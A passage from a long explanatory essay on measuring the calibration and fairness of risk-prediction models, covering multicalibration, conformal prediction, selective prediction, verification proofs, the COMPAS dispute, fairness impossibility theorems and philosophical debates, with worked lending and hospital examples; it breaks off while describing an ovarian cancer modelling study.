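which for the lender is about 0.0087. A perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of up to about 1.6σ, or 0.014. The lender's 0.012 is therefore no evidence that its scores are wrong. With 100,000 applicants and the same proportions, the error would still be 0.012 but σ would be ten times smaller, and the lender would have to conclude that its low scores were too high.

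### Calibrated overall and wrong for both groups

All these measures average over everyone, and errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of 400 applicants a score of 0.1 and the other half a score of 0.3. The applicants come equally from two groups, A and B. (These numbers are invented.)

| Score | Defaults in group A | Defaults in group B | Defaults overall |
|---|---|---|---|
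| 0.1 | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| 0.3 | 15 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but every score is twice as high as it should be in group A and too low in group B. With a threshold of 0.2, the lender refuses all 100 people in group A who have a score of 0.3. Their real default rate is 15%, which is below the threshold, so by the lender's own rule they should have received loans. The lender also loses money by refusing them, since at its usual costs it would have made 85 × 1,000 − 15 × 4,000 = 25,000 on those loans. This unfair outcome comes entirely from bad evidence, and better evidence would remove it.

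Checking calibration separately by race or sex would find the fault only if A and B were races or sexes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that puts little effort into its predictions for a poor community and gives every member the same low chance of repaying. The scores may well be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they hurt its creditworthy members, whom the lender could have identified from its data.

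Their remedy, multicalibration, starts with a collection C of groups, which may overlap. For example, C might contain every group that can be defined by combining four recorded attributes. A model is α-multicalibrated on C if, in every group, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the members, the people with any given score v have an average true probability within α of v. The definition protects groups nobody has thought to name, as long as a simple enough rule can identify them from the data.

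The algorithm for achieving this is quite simple:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from the scores of an existing model.
2. Choose a group and a narrow band of scores, and find the members of the group whose scores fall in that band. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them for whom the outcome occurs, estimated from past records.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to each of these people's scores, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
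5. Repeat for every group and band until a complete pass changes nothing. Then give everyone in the same band that band's average score.

In the example, the algorithm lowers group A's scores from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.15, and raises group B's from the same starting values to 0.15 and 0.45. Everyone in group A is now below the threshold and gets a loan. When groups overlap, correcting the scores of women may introduce errors into those of pensioners, so the algorithm may need several passes.

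The algorithm must eventually stop because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody knows what these are. When the algorithm moves 100 scores from 0.3 to the true average of 0.15, the sum of squared distances between scores and true probabilities falls by 100 × 0.15² = 2.25, however the individual probabilities vary. The sum starts no higher than the number of people and can't fall below zero, so the corrections can't continue forever. For the same reason, making any model multicalibrated in this way increases its average squared error at most slightly, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove.

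### What multicalibration costs, and whom it protects least

The main cost is data. Which people the algorithm checks next depends on its earlier corrections, so if it kept consulting the same records in the ordinary way it could end up fitting their accidents. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit what it learns from each look at the data, using methods from privacy research. The number of records they need grows in proportion to

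log(number of groups) / (α^(11/2) × γ^(3/2)),

where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Extra groups are cheap: going from a thousand to a million only doubles the requirement. Precision is expensive, because halving the tolerance α multiplies the requirement by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. Computing time is a separate problem, since it grows in proportion to the number of groups.

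Later algorithms need less data, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the minimum. If ε is the largest ECE allowed in any group, weighted by the group's size, the best possible method needs about 1/ε³ records, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/ε² for plain calibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration and 100 times as much for plain calibration. The difference disappears if the number of groups stays fixed while the data grow, because it is then possible to sort people by the exact combination of groups they belong to and use the default rate for each combination. This is of limited help, because ten overlapping groups can make 1,024 combinations.

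Errors are also harder to detect in small groups. Suppose that 45 of 100 people with a score of 0.3 default. That is 15 more than expected, or over three times the standard deviation of 4.6, so the score is almost certainly too low for them. If 9 of 20 people default, the rate is still 45%, but the excess of 3 is only about one and a half standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. For this reason, Guy and colleagues divide each group's error by its noise level. This is statistically sound, but it gives the smallest minorities the weakest protection, because a small group's error must be larger before it counts as the worst.

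Multicalibration does not correct unfairness in the records, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. A lender may have made too few loans in a community to learn who repays there, or its records may lack the information needed to identify the community's creditworthy members. Past discrimination may also have lowered people's salaries. Unlimited data would not change that, and a multicalibrated score would accurately predict the effects of the discrimination.

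### Multicalibration at Meta

For several years, companies made little use of multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, report in *MCGRAD* that engineers found it hard to say which groups to protect and would not accept any loss of performance. Their algorithm, MCGrad, needs only a list of features such as age and country. It fits decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the model is wrong, corrects the scores, and repeats this on the corrected scores. It stops when another round would make predictions worse on data it has set aside.

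Hundreds of models at Meta now use MCGrad. In live comparisons on 27 of them, it did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all scores with one fitted curve. In tests on 120 others, it lowered the ECE of 86%. Tax and colleagues looked into some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as training a model on one population and testing it on another. In a later round of 65 models, the ECE of the worst-affected tenth rose by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad can do harm when the population changes after training.

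These results show that multicalibration is practical for companies to use, but they provide little evidence about fairness, because the production figures measure performance over all cases together. The evidence about groups comes from 11 public datasets. On groups that software had generated from the features, MCGrad reduced the worst group's error, relative to noise, by 56% on average, far more than its rivals. On groups that researchers had specified in advance, it reduced the error by 54%, compared with 51% for the best rival, and performed best on only 5 of the 11 datasets. A bank that is accountable for its treatment of a particular minority should still specify that minority and test for it directly.

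### Scores that no test can distinguish from the truth

If nobody can observe true probabilities, one can at least ask whether anything observable counts against the scores. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Imagine a tester who receives a person's record together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened to that person or the result of a biased coin toss, in which the chance of a 1 equals the person's score. The tester answers "real" or "simulated". As *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) restates the definition, a model passes if every test in a chosen class behaves almost the same on both kinds of outcome:

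| Pr(test answers "real" for a real outcome) − Pr(test answers "real" for a simulated one) | ≤ ε.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the tests grow more powerful. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the model, from tests that use no information about it to tests that can use its code.

In the example with groups A and B, a tester who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell the simulation from reality, because 30% of people with a score of 0.3 default in both. A tester who also sees the group can do better by answering "simulated" whenever somebody in group A with a score of 0.3 defaults, since this happens to 30 people in the simulation and only 15 in reality. Gopalan and Hu explain that predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when no test based on scores and outcomes can succeed, and multicalibrated exactly when this also holds for tests that may use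 membership of the groups in C.

Under this definition, passing a check means only that a particular set of tests did not refute the model. Its scores may still be far from the true probabilities in ways that only other tests would reveal, so a report that a model is "calibrated" means little unless it also lists the groups and tests used.

A model can be good enough for every user without treating groups properly. Researchers call a model an omnipredictor if it does at least about as well as the best of a set of simpler rules, however its users weigh different mistakes, within a broad family of loss functions. Multicalibration was already known to produce omnipredictors, but Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026) that an omnipredictor need not be multicalibrated or even calibrated. Even its average score can be wrong by 0.25.

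A simple case shows how the construction works. Suppose that half of all people default, in a pattern too complicated for the simpler rules to detect. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 is then about as good as any of those rules. Raising the score of everyone who will default to 1, and leaving the rest at 0.5, can only help the model's users, because it moves some scores towards the truth and none away from it. But the average score is now 0.75 when only half of people default, and everyone with a score of 0.5 is certain to repay. A bank could be pleased with this model, whatever the bank's costs, even though it exaggerates the risk of every good borrower.

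Casacuberta and colleagues also show that a stricter condition, loss outcome indistinguishability, would rule this out. It requires the model's advantage over each simpler rule to roughly match the advantage one would calculate by treating its scores as true probabilities. Under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of calibration together with correct average scores in the groups that the simpler rules define. So showing that a model serves its users well does not show that it is fair to groups, which somebody has to check separately.

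### Sets of answers that are right 95% of the time

Calibration concerns probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This rate is called coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) reviews the method, which can be added to any existing model.

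The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs n past cases that played no part in training. For each of them, calculate a misfit, a number that is high when the true answer looks strange to the model. For a coverage of c, let

k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up,

and let q be the k-th smallest of the n misfits. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose misfit would be at most q.

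Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient a probability for each of four diseases, A to D. The misfit is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the disease the patient turned out to have. The hospital has 19 past patients and wants 95% coverage, so k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, and q is the largest of the 19 misfits, say 0.85. The set for a new patient then contains every disease with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives her 0.05 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.25 for D, the set is {B, D}, and the doctor can order a test to decide between them.

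The guarantee assumes that the 20 patients are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's misfit is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is the largest of the 20 is at most 1 in 20. The set leaves out her true disease only if that happens. The guarantee holds even for a very bad model, but a bad model has larger misfits and so produces larger, less useful sets. With only 18 past patients, k would be 19, but there would be no 19th misfit, so the set would have to contain all four diseases.

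In a similar example, Bellotti and Zhao write that the patient has B or D "with 95% probability". This is too strong, because the 95% is an average over patients and over the past cases the hospital happens to use. If 900 patients in 1,000 have common symptoms and get correct sets 99% of the time, the other 100 could get correct sets only 59% of the time, and the overall coverage would still be 95%. A doctor who told one of those 100 patients that her set was 95% likely to be correct would be badly wrong.

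A guarantee for each individual would be much better, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues discuss the problem in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021). When records are so detailed that no two people share one, the past cases include nobody exactly like the new patient. A method guaranteed to work for her under every possible pattern of disease must allow for patterns in which people with her exact record differ from everyone else. For numerical predictions, its intervals would need infinite average length.

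Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the population. Generally, no method can do much better than raising the overall coverage to 99.5%. Then at most 0.5% of people get a wrong set, and even if they all belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the population, only 5% of that group is affected. But this makes the sets much larger for everyone. If the list of groups is short, the hospital can do better by calculating a separate q for each group from that group's past cases. This again works worst for small groups.

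Exchangeability can also fail. Bellotti and Zhao mention a credit model built from the records of existing cardholders, who were mostly older men, and then used on younger applicants, more of whom were women. In such a case, the past misfits may be a poor guide to the new ones. Bellotti and Zhao therefore recommend testing coverage on real cases despite the mathematical guarantee.

### Declining to predict

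When an outcome has two possible values, a prediction set that contains both means the model is too uncertain to exclude either. In selective prediction, the model abstains whenever its confidence is too low, and usually a person decides instead. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) studies how to do this well and how people might abuse it.

In the lender's trial, the model made 120 mistakes among 1,000 applicants with a threshold of 0.2. Suppose it abstains on the 100 people who scored between 0.2 and 0.5. It makes 50 mistakes among the other 900, so its error rate falls from 12% to 5.6%. Whether applicants are better off depends on what happens to the 100. If a loan officer finds out more about them and can tell many of the 70 good borrowers from the 30 bad ones, abstaining has helped. If the officer refuses them all, the whole process still makes 120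 mistakes, even though the model's own error rate is 5.6%. An honest report would give the error rate for the whole process and the share of people on whom the model abstained, broken down by group.

Abstaining also works only if the model gives its lowest confidence scores to the people it is most likely to get wrong. Rabanser finds that calibration alone cannot ensure this. The usual calibration methods stretch or shrink the scores without changing their order, so a hard case that scored higher than an easy one will still score higher afterwards.

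Rabanser shows that developers can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen set of people while it remains accurate overall. A dishonest lender could use this to send every applicant from one district to a slow manual review, and cite the model's low confidence as the reason. The defence is to check calibration by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, which would show, for example, that it gives these applicants a 50% chance of defaulting when only 5% of them do. This check needs records from the district and some assurance that the lender has tested the same model that it uses.

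### Proofs for a checker who does not trust the developer

A regulator who distrusts the lender can still measure a model's error rate. About 2,050 randomly chosen cases with known outcomes are enough to estimate it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. The regulator can't easily tell whether the lender could have done much better. Finding out may seem to require training a rival model, which takes far more data.

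In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the lender could prove this to the regulator instead. In an interactive proof, a prover who may be lying exchanges messages with a verifier who has limited resources. Here the verifier has some random cases of her own and wants a model whose error is within ε of the lowest error achieved by any model in a given class. The procedure must almost always give her such a model if the prover is honest, and almost never let her accept a worse one, however the prover cheats.

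Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for one class of models, a verifier can check a model using far fewer cases than she would need to train one herself, and a single message from the prover is enough. For another class, the prover has to choose cases and ask for their outcomes, but the verifier needs only the outcomes of random cases. The researchers also construct a class for which checking takes almost as many cases as learning. Their results concern mathematically simple classes, so they do not give a regulator a ready way to check a bank's neural network. Even a model proved to be nearly the best in its class may not be good enough to act on.

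Interactive proofs of this kind let the verifier see the model, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the lender can't later claim it came from different ones. The lender can then prove statements about the committed model, for example that its false positive rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points on a certain set of records. It can also give each refused applicant a proof that the committed model produced her score. Rabanser's defence against manufactured uncertainty combines such a proof with the calibration check.

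Such a proof answers one of the usual excuses for opacity, since a company can keep its trade secrets and still submit to a test. But the proof only certifies a calculation. If the lender supplies the test records, it can pick ones on which the model does well, and the proof will still be valid. A regulator should therefore supply the records and keep them secret until the lender has committed to a model, so that the lender can't train on them. Even then, cryptography cannot show that the records resemble those of next year's applicants, or that three missed payments are a sensible definition of default. An applicant who receives a valid proof still doesn't know why the lender refused her or whether her record contains a mistake.

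Somebody also has to choose which statement the lender must prove. A lender might prove that its scores are calibrated for both men and women, while the women it refuses complain, also correctly, that its false positive rate is higher for women. When the two groups have different base rates, the lender generally cannot have both calibrated scores and equal false positive rates.

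## Mathematical conflicts between measures of fairness

This conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a tool that courts across the United States have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It produces a score from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, work and housing, but not race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, had received in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years.

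ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. It counts defendants with scores above 4 as flagged, because COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
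| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

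The developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Its *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a flag was about equally likely to be right whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that it had reported this itself and that it objected to how the mistakes were distributed. Both calculations were correct, but they used different denominators. ProPublica divided the 805 and 349 mistaken flags by the number of people with no new arrest, while the company's defence relies on dividing them by the number of flags.

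The argument over the facts has continued. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had mistakenly kept reoffenders whom they could not follow for two years while dropping non-reoffenders in the same position, so the data contain too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rates and makes the flags look more reliable than they were. It has much less effect on the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of them play no part in the risk score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports an attempt to reconstruct part of the secret formula from public data. Its results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggest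 that the scores may often contain errors.

### One equation behind both claims

By the earlier formula for the false discovery rate (FDR), a group with base rate p gets wrong and right flags in the ratio FPR × (1 − p) to TPR × p. That ratio must also equal FDR / (1 − FDR), and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. The identity holds for any such table, including ProPublica's. The product of the three factors is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

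If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For COMPAS, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio is 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were roughly calibrated for both races but found unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds, so moving the threshold would not have settled the argument.

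These differences matter to defendants when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If a judge added 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flags, then among people who would not reoffend, the average Black defendant would serve 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than the average white defendant.

The conflict does not depend on any flaw in the model. Suppose that a lender's scores are perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 applicants, that everyone scores either 0.1 or 0.6, and that the lender refuses everyone who scores 0.6. In group A 600 people have the higher score, and in group B 200 do. (These numbers are invented.)

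| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would default | 360 | 120 |
| Refused, would repay | 240 | 80 |
| Accepted, will default | 40 | 80 |
| Accepted, will repay | 360 | 720 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The lender treats everyone with the same score alike, yet it refuses good borrowers four times as often in group A as in group B.

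The lender could equalise both error rates, but only by treating people with the same score differently. It would have to choose by lottery about 138 people in group A who scored 0.6 and lend to them, and choose about 185 people in group B who scored 0.1 and refuse them. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 31% and a true positive rate of 69%. But 64% of the refusals in group B would be mistakes, compared with 40% in group A. The lender usually loses 4,000 on a default and earns 1,000 on a repaid loan, so the change would cost it about 369,000. About 166 people in group B who would have repaid their loans would no longer get them. In criminal justice, equalising error rates reduces public safety. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used data from Broward County to show that this reduction can be large.

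### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups.
- People for whom it does not occur have the same average score in both groups.

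The lender's scores meet only the calibration condition. Defaulters' scores average 0.55 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and repayers' scores average 0.30 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

According to the theorem, a model can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of defaults, so

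(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, and therefore (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

If y is less than 1, then p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, then x must be 0, so every defaulter scores 1 and every repayer scores 0.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but they do not guarantee that a useful model will. For flags, the identity allows another exception. A model that never flags anyone wrongly has false positive and false discovery rates of zero in both groups, even if it misses half the defaulters in each.

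### What does not follow

The theorem rules out exact equality, but many people would accept a small gap. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how restrictive this is in practice. They found many models with only small gaps between groups in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of flags that are right, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets and found that small gaps can be easier to achieve when the organisation can flag only a few people.

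The identity helps explain both results. Suppose that two groups have base rates of 30% and 25%, and that in each group the model catches half the defaulters and 30% of its flags are wrong. The false positive rates are then 9.2% and 7.1%, a gap of about two percentage points. If the lender flags half as many people in each group and the same share of flags are wrong, the rates fall to 4.6% and 3.6%, and the gap to about one point. But good borrowers in the group with the higher base rate are still wrongly refused about 1.3 times as often as those in the other group. Flagging fewer people has therefore made the model fairer if fairness is measured by the difference between the rates, but not if it is measured by their ratio.

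It also does not follow that reducing one gap must widen another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for the total. For any model whose scores are calibrated overall,

weighted gaps in average scores + weighted gap in calibration = average squared error × (a − b),

where a is group A's share of all the people who default and b is its share of all the people who repay. The weights are larger for outcomes and scores that are common and that both groups share. In the lender's case a is 0.667, b is 0.429 and the average squared error is 0.15, so the total is about 0.036.

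The lender cannot change a and b by changing its model, but it can reduce the error. Suppose it obtains records of savings and learns from them that a quarter of the people who scored 0.6 in each group are certain to repay. It lowers their scores to 0, gives them loans, and raises the others' scores to 0.8. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 15% in group A and from 10% to about 4% in group B. The true positive rates don't change, and the false discovery rate is 20% in both groups. The gap in false positive rates has shrunk without widening either of the other two gaps, and the total has fallen to 0.024. But one part of that total, the gap between the average scores of defaulters in the two groups, has grown from 0.15 to 0.21, and the lender still refuses good borrowers four times as often in group A as in group B.

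If a repair leaves the average squared error unchanged, the total of the gaps also stays the same, so the repair can only trade one gap for another. If it makes predictions worse, the total grows. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one gap tended to increase both another gap and the total. COMPAS probably left some room for better predictions, since it ranked only about 66% of pairs of defendants correctly, and its developer describes 70% as the usual sign of satisfactory accuracy. The total is a limited measure of fairness, however, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and a total near zero can hide two large gaps.

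Hiding group membership from the model does not resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, when base rates differ, removing every trace of group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. A more promising approach is to keep the scores calibrated and equalise the error rates of the decisions, as the lender did with its lottery. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out exactly when suitable scores exist, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts. This approach is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the average scores and the false discovery rates still differ. The theorem also applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't. For a numerical outcome, such as the amount a borrower repays, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect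 model that meets all the conditions even though the two groups have different averages.

### The argument that only calibration matters

If no model can satisfy every measure, some of the measures may have nothing to do with fairness, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each receive a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and who are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the predictor doesn't use the room, so it seems impossible to call it unfair to the people in either room.

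Suppose each person in two rooms has a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a predictor predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B, and heads predictions are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists as proposed requirements of fairness, this predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict.

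The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair in themselves, but it shows much less about COMPAS. Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, while race influences both the features people have and how they behave. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. His remedy in that case might be to set a different threshold for each group or change social policy, without changing the prediction.

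One reply, *People Are Not Coins*, disputes the analogy more directly. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the paper's authors says that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that the criteria it rejects might be necessary for some of them. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's score comes from what other people with similar records did, and he may reasonably ask why their behaviour should count against him. The difference is real, but his objection is to judging individuals from statistics at all. Equal false positive rates would not answer it, because his score would still come from other people's records.

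### Do unequal errors show unequal concern?

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a more modest case for considering error rates. According to Hedden, she treats a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as possible evidence of unfairness, but does not require the ratios to be equal. A difference may mean that the people who designed or used the model cared more about one kind of mistake for one group than for the other. For COMPAS, the ratio is 45 / 28, or about 1.6, for Black defendants and 23 / 48, or about 0.5, for white defendants. On its face, the tool erred towards detention for Black defendants and towards release for white defendants.

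Even as evidence, the ratio needs careful interpretation. The lender in the example above weighs a default and a lost customer identically for everyone, yet its ratio is 4 in group A and 0.25 in group B, entirely because the groups differ in how many people have high scores. A gap in the ratios is a good reason to ask how somebody chose the threshold and whether it is the same for everyone, but the gap alone isn't enough to answer either question.

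Calibration is also disputed as a measure of fairness. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, show that under reasonable conditions ordinary training makes a model roughly calibrated within groups, even when nobody tries to make it fair. A developer who points to calibration may therefore have shown only that the model fits its data. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, nobody thinks a lack of calibration always means unfair bias, so it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

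People usually defend calibration by saying that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it cannot do this, because each person belongs to many groups. In her example Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but a judge cannot work out from this which figure applies to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect model could be calibrated in every group, since for any other model one can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

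ProPublica found, for example, that 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who had heard that a given score indicated the same risk for Black and white defendants could still have badly overestimated the risk of a Black woman. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Hu says that her argument also undermines other group measures, including equal error rates, when people use them to support claims about fairness to individuals. Under her argument, calibration can still be used to check for faults, but only in the groups that someone has thought to test.

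Some philosophers would weaken calibration until it no longer conflicts with equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, defend a condition they call spanning, which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores the model gives. This avoids the impossibility result but permits very inaccurate scores. The lender could swap its two scores, giving 0.6 to its safest applicants and 0.1 to its riskiest, and still satisfy spanning in both groups.

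### Where the numbers come from

All these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may not match what happened. ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on defendants' behavior. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates would then be 40% and 20%. A score could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still misestimate reoffending, and the seemingly unavoidable conflict between the measures would result from unequal policing.

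*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) uses a similar worry to argue against purely statistical criteria. It compares two systems that direct the police, one that predicts crime from historical records and one that detects it in video footage. If the police concentrate on minority neighbourhoods, both systems produce more false alarms there. Most people nevertheless find the predictive system more objectionable, even when the false positive rates are equal. The paper proposes testing whether the evidence would still be informative in a world without the injustice. Footage of a robbery would still be informative, but an arrest record that reflects biased policing might not be. The test explains why two systems with the same error rates can differ morally, but applying it to a real model requires knowing how much of the data results from past injustice, which can rarely be measured.

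Even with reliable records, the right measure may depend on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing false negative rates when a flag leads only to further review, and false positive rates when it leads to detention, because each false positive then means detaining someone who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a score that a doctor interprets with a single threshold. Amsterdam had to make a similar choice for its welfare check. These suggestions are reasonable, but they depend on a judgment about which mistake is worse, and the people harmed by each may well disagree.

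These measures all compare one group with another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only some people regard fairness as essentially comparative. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, people could still object to locking someone up for crimes they have not committed. He thinks fairness measures should be used as diagnostics that can alert us to discrimination, not as constraints for a model to satisfy.

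His example of what can go wrong is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its products predict job performance. A program that picked applicants at random would, on average, have the same false positive and true positive rates in every group.

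## Retraining experiments: how much one person's score depends on the modeller's choices

Two models can have the same error rates in every group and still score the same applicant differently. Calibration, the AUROC and comparisons between groups measure performance over many people, so they don't show whether one person's score would have been different if the developer had made other reasonable choices. Researchers can test this by retraining the model many times with different choices and comparing the same person's scores.

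### Choosing the predictors means choosing the group

A model learns a person's score from other people's records, so the score is always a rate in some group. Everyone belongs to many such groups, called reference classes, and their rates differ. The reference class problem therefore arises when the developer chooses the predictors, before any judge has to interpret the score.

Suppose that 10% of a lender's past borrowers aged 30 defaulted, as did 25% of its past borrowers of all ages who rented their homes. The lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. A 30-year-old tenant then gets a loan if the lender records only age, but not if it records only housing. The lender could use both facts, but it may have had only 20 tenants aged 30. If 3 of them defaulted, the rate is 15%, but the true figure could easily be between 5% and 36%. As the lender adds more facts, eventually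 no past borrower matches the applicant on all of them.

Some philosophers recommend using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, but someone has to decide what counts as reliable. Hu quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, who considers the prospects for a theory of the right reference class "dim". Because narrow groups contain few cases, developers assume a pattern, for example that renting raises the risk equally at every age. The applicant's score then depends on that assumption as well as on the choice of predictors.

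### 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much such choices matter in diagnosing ovarian cancer. The models estimate the risk that a suspicious tumour is malignant, which helps doctors decide whether to refer the patient for specialised surgery. The researchers' preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: the patient's age, the tumour's diameter, how much of the tumour is solid, the level of the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the tumour has small projections with blood flow.

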